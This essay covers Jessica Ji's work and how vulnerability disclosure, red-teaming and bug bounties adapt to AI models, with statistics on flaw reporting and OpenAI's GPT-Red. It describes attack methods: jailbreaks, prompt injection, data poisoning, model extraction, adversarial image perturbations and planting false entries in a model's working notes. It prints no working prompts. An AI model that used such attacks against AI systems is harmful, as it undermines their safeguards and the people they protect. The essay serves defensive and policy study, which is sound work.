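# Jessica Ji on Adapting Vulnerability Disclosure to AI Systems

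## Jessica Ji's work and how software flaws are normally disclosed

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could exploit. Disclosing it means reporting it to someone who can repair it and telling the public afterwards. Researchers, software companies and governments have developed this procedure over roughly forty years, and it is now fairly settled for ordinary programs. It is much less settled for artificial intelligence, where the fault may lie in behaviour a model learned from data rather than in a specific line of code.

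Jessica Ji is a senior research analyst on the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Ji studied computer science at Princeton and security studies at Georgetown, and worked in San Francisco as a software engineer at the travel company Expedia Group before moving into policy research. According to the Aspen Security Forum's biography, Ji's research interests are AI and cybersecurity, and the testing and governance of AI systems.

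CSET is a think tank, and its readership shapes what Ji writes. In Claroty's 2026 podcast interview *Jessica Ji on Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity*, Ji said CSET writes mainly for US policymakers in the executive branch and Congress, though it also talks to companies, state officials and foreign governments. The CyberAI Project began when CSET was founded in 2019. Its early papers, written before anyone could buy access to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), were about how machine learning might help defenders classify threats.

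Ji has written and spoken about parts of the disclosure process: how testers find flaws in AI models, what they should report, who ends up installing the patches, and what the government should coordinate. None of the work CSET lists under Ji's name is a study of disclosure itself.

### Who wrote what

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, and Wyatt Hoffman, a former research fellow there, wrote CSET's paper on disclosure, *Securing AI: How Traditional Vulnerability Disclosure Must Adapt*. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that flaws in machine learning models are harder to patch than ordinary bugs and that disclosure practice has to change as a result. Ji is not named as an author or in the acknowledgments, though the brief is easy to credit to her because she works on the same project and has since published with one of its two authors. The brief came out in March 2022, and the earliest item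 on CSET's list of Ji's work is a comment on the cybersecurity workforce, written with Ali Crawford, from November of that year.

So the arguments in *Securing AI* are Lohn and Hoffman's. Ji may agree with most of them, but the op-ed she wrote with Lohn four years later addresses a different question and does not show that she does.

For Ji's own views the sources are shorter and more scattered. In order of date, the main ones are these:

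- October 2023: CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a blog post about a term that AI developers borrowed from cybersecurity. AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. CSET's newsletter of that month credits the post to Ji alone.
- September 2024: CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), a follow-up from DEF CON, the annual hacker convention, where participants had practised reporting flaws in a language model. CSET's blog index gives two authors, Ji and Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET.
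- October and November 2024: two longer CSET reports with several authors each. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, by Kyle Crichton, Ji, Kyle Miller and others, came out of a workshop. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, by Ji, Jenny Jun, Maggie Wu and Rebecca Gelles, is about the bugs that language models introduce when they write software.
- Spring 2025: CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a post on the shortcomings of red-teaming as a method. CSET's newsletter again names Ji as the only author. Ji also moderated a CSET panel on the subject that March, and in August gave a talk at DEF CON with Evelyn Yee, which HackerOne's *DEF CON 33* describes as treating red-teaming as a form of evaluation.
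- July 2026: CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), an op-ed by Ji and Lohn that calls for a long-term, government-led cyber defence strategy. The Claroty interview followed within about two weeks.
- 2026, in the press: comments to reporters, among them one for an MIT Technology Review article on an automated red-teaming system at OpenAI, which CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) records, and one for a WIRED article on FLARE-AI, a crowdsourced platform meant to make AI more transparent and accountable.
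- August 2026: a DEF CON poster by Ji and Shea-Blymyer, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, for which the two interviewed 17 people who do this testing for a living.

These works are not equally good evidence of what Ji thinks. The 2023 post is the simplest case because she wrote it alone and argued a position. She is also the sole author of the 2025 post, but it draws on a December 2024 CSET workshop of academics, officials and people from industry, and some of its sentences report what participants said. One example is the statement that participants from every background wanted more transparency from AI companies. A few lines later, Ji writes, without attributing the point to the workshop, that in cybersecurity "public disclosure practices are essential for building a secure software ecosystem", and that AI testing may have more to learn from them. That one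 sentence is about as direct an endorsement of disclosure as a model for AI as she has published. The 2024 infrastructure report needs the same care, and Ji's own views are harder to identify in it because its many authors signed it jointly. The poster summarises interviews, so its recommendations are partly those of the 17 practitioners.

### One bug, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells a program for viewing photographs. Every image file begins with the picture's width and height, which the program uses to decide how much memory to set aside. It then copies in the picture data without checking that the data fits. This works for normal files, but an attacker can build a file that declares a tiny picture and contains a large one. When someone opens it, the extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can get the computer to run that data as instructions and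 so take control of the computer.

A researcher finds the mistake, perhaps by feeding the program thousands of damaged files and watching for crashes. Publishing straight away would warn users but leave them exposed until a fix arrived. Keeping quiet would leave them unprotected if a criminal later found the same bug. Most of the profession has settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports the vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, then publishes once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed.

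The researcher sends the private report to the vendor, the company that makes the program. The report describes the fault, identifies the affected version, and usually includes a file that triggers the crash. This file is a simple proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the vulnerability. If the vendor does not answer, or if many companies have built the same faulty component into their products, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, does similar work. A coordinator finds the right contacts, passes on the report, and gets everyone to agree on a publication date. CERT/CC's long-standing default deadline is 45 days from the first report, while Google's Project Zero, a team that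 looks for bugs in other companies' products, has generally allowed 90.

All of this assumes that there is a vendor, that an outsider can identify it, and that the vendor can change the product.

Bug bounties are also used at this early stage. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, with larger sums for more dangerous ones. Some companies run their own, and others hire a firm such as HackerOne. The terms define a scope, which covers the products people may test, the kinds of fault that earn money, and what testers must not do, such as read customers' data. The scope is easy to write for the photo viewer, because nobody disputes that a picture should not be able to take over a computer. A company that could not say in advance what counts as a fault would have trouble writing one.

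Next the vendor confirms the report. An engineer opens the file in the same version of the program and checks that it crashes in the same way. If it doesn't, the vendor and the researcher compare operating systems and settings until it does. The engineer can then trace the crash to the copying step and judge how serious the flaw is. This process assumes that the fault is reproducible, meaning that the same input to the same version causes the same failure every time, on both the researcher's computer and the vendor's.

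The next step is the patch, a change to the program meant to remove the vulnerability. In this case a programmer adds a line or two that compare the size of the data with the size of the reserved memory and reject the file if it is too big. Lohn and Hoffman describe the typical repair as a fairly simple and localised change to the code once someone has spotted the oversight. Disclosure guidance relies heavily on such repairs. Allen Householder and colleagues wrote in the *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in a passage that Lohn and Hoffman quote, that in most cases "knowledge of a vulnerability leads the vendor to create and issue a fix". US government policy on the vulnerabilities that its own agencies discover also starts from the expectation that somebody will patch them. The guidance allows for mitigations as a fallback when a patch is slow or never comes. These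 lower the risk without removing the vulnerability, for example by telling users not to open pictures from strangers.

Before publication, the bug gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known software vulnerabilities. Each identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The non-profit MITRE runs the list with US government funding, and many large vendors are allowed to assign numbers for their own products. The identifier lets a vendor's notice, a newspaper article and a company's scanning tool all refer to the same bug. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. The photo viewer's bug would have its own CVE number but share the CWE entry "out-of-bounds write" with thousands of bugs in unrelated programs. In the Claroty interview, Ji recalled a scare over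 MITRE's funding for the two catalogues a year or more earlier. She described it as a near miss in which a failure of routine paperwork could have wasted years of work.

The vendor now releases the patch along with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions, the version that fixes them and the CVE number. The vendor often thanks the researcher in the advisory. Users then need to install the patch quickly, because attackers also read advisories, and a competent attacker can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed.

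The last step, installation, is slower than it sounds. Some programs update themselves. Otherwise, as Lohn and Hoffman explain, users or their security teams have to find out which vulnerabilities are in their systems and decide which to deal with first. They can install the patch, adopt a workaround or, at the extreme, remove the program. Two things make this manageable. A security team can tell from the version number whether a computer has the bug. The vendor also publishes a cryptographic hash of the patch, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone tampered with the file. Both checks work only because every copy of a given version is identical, byte for byte.

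Security professionals know that the process is messier in practice. Lohn and Hoffman cite Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities whose fixes came slowly and reduced computers' performance. They also cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, which they say hit Britain's National Health Service hard because it still relied on Windows XP, an operating system too old to have a patch available.

Ji's main contribution on ordinary software concerns this last stage. In the CyberScoop op-ed, Ji and Lohn accept that AI companies can now use their strongest models to find vulnerabilities and write patches. They argue that it is harder to check that the patches work and to install them on important systems without breaking anything, above all in critical infrastructure such as power and water, where the equipment is fragile, the staff are few and the machines can't stop. Ji similarly said in the interview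 that people have good incentives to discover vulnerabilities, while the defenders who must deal with the discoveries are falling behind. Ji wanted someone to say publicly how many months or years the patching would really take. This is a policy analyst's reading of the problem, and Ji offered no figures and deferred to practitioners. But it fits what Lohn and Hoffman describe, because patches don't protect systems until they are installed.

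Even so, the procedure was built around cases like the photo viewer, and it works there because the program has a known vendor, the fault shows up every time, the repair takes a line or two of code, and all the copies are alike. These facts may not all hold for a machine learning model. Its behaviour comes from training data, and its makers often tailor it to individual users. A language model can also answer the same question differently on two successive tries.

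## Deciding what counts as a model flaw and reporting it

Someone who gets a chatbot to misbehave often has to argue that the behavior is a flaw, unlike the researcher who crashed the photo viewer. Most of Ji's writing on AI testing is about what testers are looking for and what their findings prove.

### Prompting and hacking

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge was to make a model confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number. The organisers called this red-teaming, which in security means attacking a building or network the way a real intruder would. In the post CSET published that October, Ji doubted that the term fitted. Contestants were mostly typing requests, hoping to find a jailbreak, an input that makes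 a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Ji agreed with experts who thought this was closer to stress testing, in which engineers push a program to its limits and watch how it behaves.

Ji's main worry was that such a contest, which relies on typed prompts, would mostly miss several kinds of attack. An attacker can steal the model and run it without the developer's restrictions, poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model something harmful, or extract private data through a plugin, the add-on software that connects a chatbot to other services. Typed prompts also can't test the many AI systems that don't take typed input. Ji wanted testing to cover both safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) and security (defence against attackers). She also warned that if regulators required "red-teaming" without defining it, companies could interpret the requirement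 almost any way they liked.

In CSET's 2024 follow-up, Ji and Shea-Blymyer reported that people at DEF CON nearly always used "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model. The two researchers still held that prompting a model and attacking the software around it are separate tests, and that neither can replace the other.

### Generative Red Team 2

Generative Red Team 2, the event they had gone to see, was an attempt to apply vulnerability reporting to a language model. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a second model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests and answers. Participants received a model card, which is a developer's description of a model and how it is meant to behave. Behaviour counted as a flaw if it departed significantly from the card. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, participants had to show that their inputs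 were statistically likely to produce bad output, not just that they had done so once.

Some of the card's claims were numerical. Shea-Blymyer, who competed and wrote about the competition for CSET, recalled one that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues explain in *To Err is AI* (2024) that the organisers deliberately made the claims too ambitious so that participants would have something to find. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Human judges assessed whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation.

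The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the hacker had demonstrated only one instance of a known kind of failure. That would be a good report for ordinary software. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who kept submitting single prompts that worked and grew frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the judges added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and reserved $500 for systematic failures. Hackers then began mass-producing jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the $50 bounty for them. The engineer adapted and earned $2,350.

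Shea-Blymyer won the prize for best single submission by reading the model card closely and noticing that it did not cover legal advice. Shea-Blymyer then asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist, including a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill", and it supplied a bill number and details. The first submission had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. After receiving the full set, the organisers changed the model card to warn users against relying on the model for professional advice.

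That outcome is odd by the standards of the photo viewer, because the organisers changed a document, not the model. The warning may still help. Lawyers had already filed invented cases that chatbots gave them, and McGregor and colleagues expected the warning to make a repeat much less likely among responsible users. They also expected the reports to improve later versions of OLMo. But if a flaw is a departure from the card, a developer can remove flaws by promising less, and would have none if the card promised nothing. McGregor and colleagues see part of this problem, and suggest that developers list the uses a model is fit for as well as the ones they rule out.

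Judging was also hard because whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the country. Some reports also turned out to be about how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, but nothing guaranteed that OLMo would. A hacker could find the resulting failure but have no way of knowing which component had caused it.

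Ji and Shea-Blymyer called the event's emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction. They were less sure about automation. Software can send the same prompt a hundred times, which is useful when answers vary, but someone still has to decide which failures to look for. The judges in Las Vegas read every report by hand, and the organisers found automatic scoring more confusing than useful. CSET's later survey of red-teaming tools, which Ji commented on in draft, found that more than half of the evaluation tools used AI models as scorers, and that the documentation did not guarantee the scores were reliable. Newer automated attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, also need someone to define what counts as a failure.

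### How many failures make a flaw

An invented example shows why the judges wanted so many prompts. Suppose a chatbot's model card promises that it will refuse at least 95% of requests for a private person's home address. A tester writes 20 such requests, runs each once and gets an address six times. The observed failure rate is 30%, but another 20 requests might have produced four failures, or nine. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around the true rate:

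(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six failures in 20 runs give an interval of about 15% to 52%. The whole interval is above the card's 5% limit, so the tester has good evidence of a flaw.

The developer changes the model, the tester runs 20 more requests, and two fail, down from six. The new range is about 3% to 30%, which overlaps the old one, and a true failure rate of 20% would fit both results. Overlap is only a rough test, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the change had done nothing, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as six and two nearly a quarter of the time. So 20 runs were too few to show that the fix worked, even though they were enough to report the flaw. With 100 runs before and after, and the same failure rates, the ranges would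 be about 22% to 40% and 6% to 17%. Those don't overlap, though the chatbot would still be missing its target.

The engineer with the photo viewer needed to open one file, once before the patch and once after.

The formula also treats the 20 requests as a fair sample of all such requests. They rarely are, because red-teamers choose requests they expect to make the model fail. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2 logged every prompt, so nobody could hide the runs in which the model did not fail, but logging didn't make the prompts typical of what users ask.

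### Four problems with red-teaming

If none of the 20 requests had failed after the fix, the interval would still have reached 16%. Ji made the general point in her 2025 post for CSET that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that none does. People still hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. Ji treated this measurement problem as the first of four challenges. She suggested testing a model with and without its safeguards to see what they add, and measuring how much a prompt has to change before it gets past a new version of the model.

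She added that the results depend on who sets up the exercise, because the organizers guess in advance which harms matter and recruit and instruct testers accordingly. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) supports her with evidence from past exercises and simulations. Changing the type of risk named in the instructions affected what testers got a model to produce about as much as changing the model did. If testers report few harms in some area, it may only be because nobody told them to look there.

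The second challenge is scope. Most exercises test a model by itself, but many of the harms people worry about arise in larger systems. Ji's example is an app that passes data between a language model and other online services, such as a search engine. Testing the model alone won't expose failures in those connections. The WildGuard mix-up was a small example of this problem. An exercise's results also may not hold after the developer updates the model. Ji proposed testing whole systems, repeating the tests regularly and releasing models to small groups first. She also raised the idea of defining the few things a model may do instead of listing everything it may not, which is close to what McGregor and colleagues recommend for model cards.

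The third is transparency, and here Ji appeals to public disclosure in cybersecurity. She accepts that companies have reasons to keep test details private, including the risk of helping attackers, but wants outsiders to know enough to assess an exercise. Her appeal is therefore mainly about publishing how companies test. It doesn't settle when a researcher who has found a particular jailbreak should publish it, though it suggests she has some sympathy for publication.

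The last challenge is incentives. Ji considered making AI companies liable for the harm their models cause, which might lead them to test more thoroughly. But she noted that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability wouldn't necessarily make companies more open. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They give no example of a company doing this, but if they are right, liability without a duty to answer reports could make reporting worse.

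### What testers want in a report

Ji and Shea-Blymyer's 2026 interviews take up the problem from the testers' side. The abstract by Ji and Shea-Blymyer describes reporting as inconsistent, because each exercise depends heavily on the organisation that runs it and the threats it has in mind. The practitioners agreed on four things that every report needs:

- **The threat model.** This is an account of the system under test, who might cause harm with it and how. For the invented chatbot, it would say whether the tester was imitating a stalker or a careless user.
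- **Details of the method.** Without the prompts, the number of runs and the version of the model, nobody can tell 6 failures in 20 from 6 in 2,000.
- **The harms that came up in testing.** "The model failed" could mean that it gave out a real address or that it made one up.
- **Information that helps someone reduce the risk.** This might be a pattern in the prompts that worked, which the developer could then train against or block.

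(The examples are illustrations and don't come from the interviews.) The photo viewer's vendor would recognize much of the list, since it also expects to learn the version, the method and the consequences. The threat model is the more notable addition. A security researcher can often leave it out because nobody wants strangers running code on their computer, but one user may consider a chatbot's answer harmful while another finds it useful.

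Seventeen interviews can show what testers want, but not whether developers fix more flaws when testers get it. The four items also cover only what a report should contain, not who should receive it or whether anyone should pay for it.

### Whether bug bounties carry over

Ji does not appear to have published a detailed position on bug bounties, so the evidence here comes from other people.

The broadest survey is *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, but only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often those policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope.

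| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 1 | 6 |

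Companies readily accept reports of the attacks that Ji said in 2023 a prompting contest would miss, but they tend to refuse the kind of finding the contest produced. The reasons for refusal that Piao and colleagues collected from the policies match the assumptions behind ordinary disclosure quite closely. Eight companies said such reports showed no real security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and two said they could not patch it.

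The counts are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection bug although its policy doesn't mention prompt injection. The survey also stops in August 2025, and some companies have since gone further. By mid-2026, OpenAI was running a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security one. For attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This is a sensible way to adapt reproducibility to AI, but it excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, which could still succeed against many people if a thief sent the same malicious email to thousands.

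That programme still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI also pays more for conventional bugs. SecurityWeek put the top safety reward at $7,500, while Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Jailbreakers can earn more elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described a contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models.

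OpenAI does pay well for one kind of jailbreak. In July 2026 it doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, meaning a single technique that works across many harmful requests (OpenAI 2026). Applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for the scheme's predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

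Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date, whereas coordinated disclosure sets a deadline. They quote Anthropic's equivalent programme as forbidding disclosure of even "resolved" jailbreaks without consent. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company and got only an automated reply. However, OpenAI's published terms support their point about secrecy. Companies have good reason to keep a working method for getting weapons advice secret, but that is a weak reason to hide that a jailbreak existed after they have fixed it.

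Their other main complaint is that companies grade reports themselves, against criteria that researchers often can't see, and have a reason to score them low. There has been some progress on this, as Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

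Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software bug. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the bug, but would score zero today. Anthropic also lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note approvingly that researchers need not sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing. The programme pays nothing, however, and Anthropic still does the grading, although a published scale at least lets researchers dispute the grade.

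Other large developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers such a programme the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

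## Why model flaws are hard to patch

Google's case against a disclosure programme for jailbreaks depends on how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Software vendors can usually correct a program once they learn of a bug, but a jailbreak may leave an AI developer with nothing comparable to correct.

### A fault with no faulty line

A language model is a fairly short program plus billions of numbers, called parameters. The program multiplies and adds these numbers to turn a prompt into an answer, and it normally works as its programmers intended. Training software, rather than a person, set the parameters by running the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to bring the output a little closer to the target output. If the hypothetical chatbot gives out home addresses, the cause is spread across many parameters that also help it write letters and give directions.

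Suppose a simplified image classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values between 0 and 1 per pixel, or 150,528 values. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank". An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower all the others by 0.01, a change few people would notice. Each adjustment adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add about 15. Random speckle of the same strength would typically move the total by about 0.04, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. No single weight is wrong, and changing a hundred of them would barely affect the attack. Real classifiers are much more complicated, but small changes can build up in them in a similar way.

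The chatbot's developer can retrain the model on better data, which is slow and expensive. It can instead train the existing model further on examples of polite refusal, but this changes parameters that other tasks rely on, and the chatbot may start refusing to give the address of a shop. It can also add a filter without changing the model, but the filter will miss some requests. With any of these fixes, the failure rates before and after may overlap so much that nobody can tell whether the fix worked.

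Some flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs. The attacks on machine learning that Lohn and Hoffman list include some that exploit mistakes in the surrounding software to get into the computer running it. A programmer can patch those mistakes because they are in specific lines of code.

### Lohn and Hoffman's four differences

*Securing AI* predates ChatGPT, and most of its examples are image classifiers and similar systems. Lohn and Hoffman first argue that patches for such systems tend to fix only part of the problem and make the system less accurate. They cite the winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers against doctored pictures. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, even after extra training on more than a billion images, and doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time.

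Their other figure is $4.6 million, the estimated cost of retraining OpenAI's GPT-3 to fix a bug in its training data. OpenAI noticed the bug but decided that fixing it wasn't worth the cost. The example is weaker than it looks because the estimate came from Lambda, which sells computing power, and the bug gave attackers nothing to exploit. OpenAI had failed to filter some test questions out of the training data, which made GPT-3's test scores harder to trust. Still, the example shows that a developer may knowingly leave a fault in place because of the cost of retraining.

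Many machine learning systems are what Lohn and Hoffman call inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows about a weakness and can't or won't remove it. Sometimes a fix would do more harm than the flaw. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none. This matters because some disclosure policies exclude systems that can't be fixed. The British government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one hole in it brings no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman worried that the same reasoning would keep users of AI systems from learning about flaws. They thought there was less reason to delay disclosure when no patch was coming.

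A flaw may also exist in only one user's copy of a model. For example, a phone that keeps learning its owner's face might accept a particular fake that no other phone would. The vendor then can't tell from a version number who is at risk, and can't easily write one patch for everyone or check afterwards who is safe.

Lohn and Hoffman argued that working attacks on machine learning were brittle. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier in a laboratory, but in the field a single frame from a bad angle could reveal it. They concluded that publishing a proof-of-concept exploit was less dangerous for machine learning than for ordinary software. It was also more useful, because a security team with a customised model may have to try the attack to find out whether it works.

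Lohn and Hoffman advised prioritising mitigations over patches and informing users as well as vendors. A mitigation might be a second, independent sensor, or a way of collecting training data that makes tampering harder. A phone's owner could turn off face unlock or keep sensitive files elsewhere. They expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users as a result, and warned organisations that they might need bigger security teams.

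### Where Ji's work meets theirs

Ji's clearest link to Lohn and Hoffman's *Securing AI* is an endnote in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024). That report says that some AI incidents may have no easily defined remedy or patch, and that dealing with them will take additional mitigation strategies. It cites a 2023 CSET report by Micah Musser and colleagues for the first point and *Securing AI* for the second. Ji helped organise the workshop behind the 2024 report and is one of its 15 authors. She has therefore put her name to Lohn and Hoffman's main practical conclusion, though only in a sentence or two of a jointly written document.

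The report also explains why such flaws are awkward for power and water companies. Regulators have taught these companies to think in terms of rules they either meet or break. Because a model's output is probabilistic, they can't guarantee that it will never do something a rule forbids. Crichton and colleagues want them to aim to make harm less likely, which is the most a partial patch can do.

In Ji's other 2024 report, *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues gave five models 67 requests for programs in C, a language in which memory mistakes are easy to make. They checked the results with ESBMC, a tool that searches for ways a program could behave unsafely, such as writing past the end of its reserved memory. About 48% of the snippets compiled but contained a bug that the tool caught, and about 30% passed. The rest did not compile, or the tool could not finish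 checking them.

These figures are weak evidence about the tools programmers use today. The tests date from early 2024, three of the five models were small, and the requests came from a collection designed to provoke bugs. Ji and her co-authors call the result a rough upper bound on the insecure code that models produce with minimal intervention.

Some of the bugs were the same kind as the photo viewer's, and a programmer could fix each one the same way. But correcting a snippet doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake for the next user. The report warns that patching a model's outputs may never be completely reliable. One reason, shown in a study it cites, is that a mitigation that helps with one model can backfire with another. When researchers told four models to answer as a security expert would, three wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities, but Google's Gemini wrote code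 with more.

The two CSET papers seem to disagree about who should do the work. Lohn and Hoffman expected more of it to fall on users. Ji and colleagues say that checking AI-written code already falls mainly on users, who should not bear the burden alone. They want AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data and test models for security, and they want companies that sell coding tools to build in checks.

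Lohn and Hoffman were discussing flaws in the model itself, while Ji and her co-authors were discussing the code it produces. Someone could accept both Lohn and Hoffman's forecast and the judgment in Ji's report about what is fair and effective. Still, the objection in Ji's report also applies to Lohn and Hoffman's advice. A small business that has nobody to review code probably has nobody to weigh the risks of an unpatchable model, however well a disclosure explains them.

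### Jailbreaks and GPT-Red

Chatbots have undermined part of the 2022 argument. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other affected seven. Lohn and Hoffman's view that exploits are fairly safe to publish does not carry over well to jailbreaks, because these attacks were not brittle or specific to one user's copy, and anyone can paste text into a chatbot. The coordinator rated the two techniques as low in severity on their own but was worried because they worked nearly everywhere.

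The CERT Coordination Center wrote in its notice that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to block the jailbreaks, but it didn't describe the alterations. The only vendor statement in the notice is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The notice lists six other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as not having sent a statement. It also gives no version number for a fix, so a reader can't check whether a given chatbot is still vulnerable.

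A company that hosts a chatbot runs the model on its own computers, so unlike the photo viewer's developer, it can change the model for every customer at once without waiting for them to install an update. Lohn and Hoffman's concern about many slightly different copies applies better to models that people download and modify.

The best evidence that developers can reduce model flaws comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. It rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that worked, and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026.

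An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that inserts a false entry into a model's working notes. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, and also tested whether the model had simply started refusing more requests. The comparison with 2022 is loose because image classifiers and chatbots face different attacks, but making a model more secure evidently doesn't always lower its accuracy by 17 points.

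A correctly patched photo viewer rejects the oversized file every time, but GPT-5.6 Sol still fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 2,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The 0.05% rate is also an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, good and bad. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of the strongest attacks had worked on GPT-5 and just under 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

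OpenAI ran these tests itself, and GPT-5.6 did best against GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained with. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation or are hidden in images, so the low failure rates are little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists either kind. Human testers also miss attacks. In a rerun of an earlier contest against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and people found one in 13%.

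Ji told MIT Technology Review that the results looked "very promising". She expected human expertise to remain very important and thought it would be useful to know where human testing is needed most. Her brief comments fit her earlier argument that red-teaming can't prove a model has no weaknesses.

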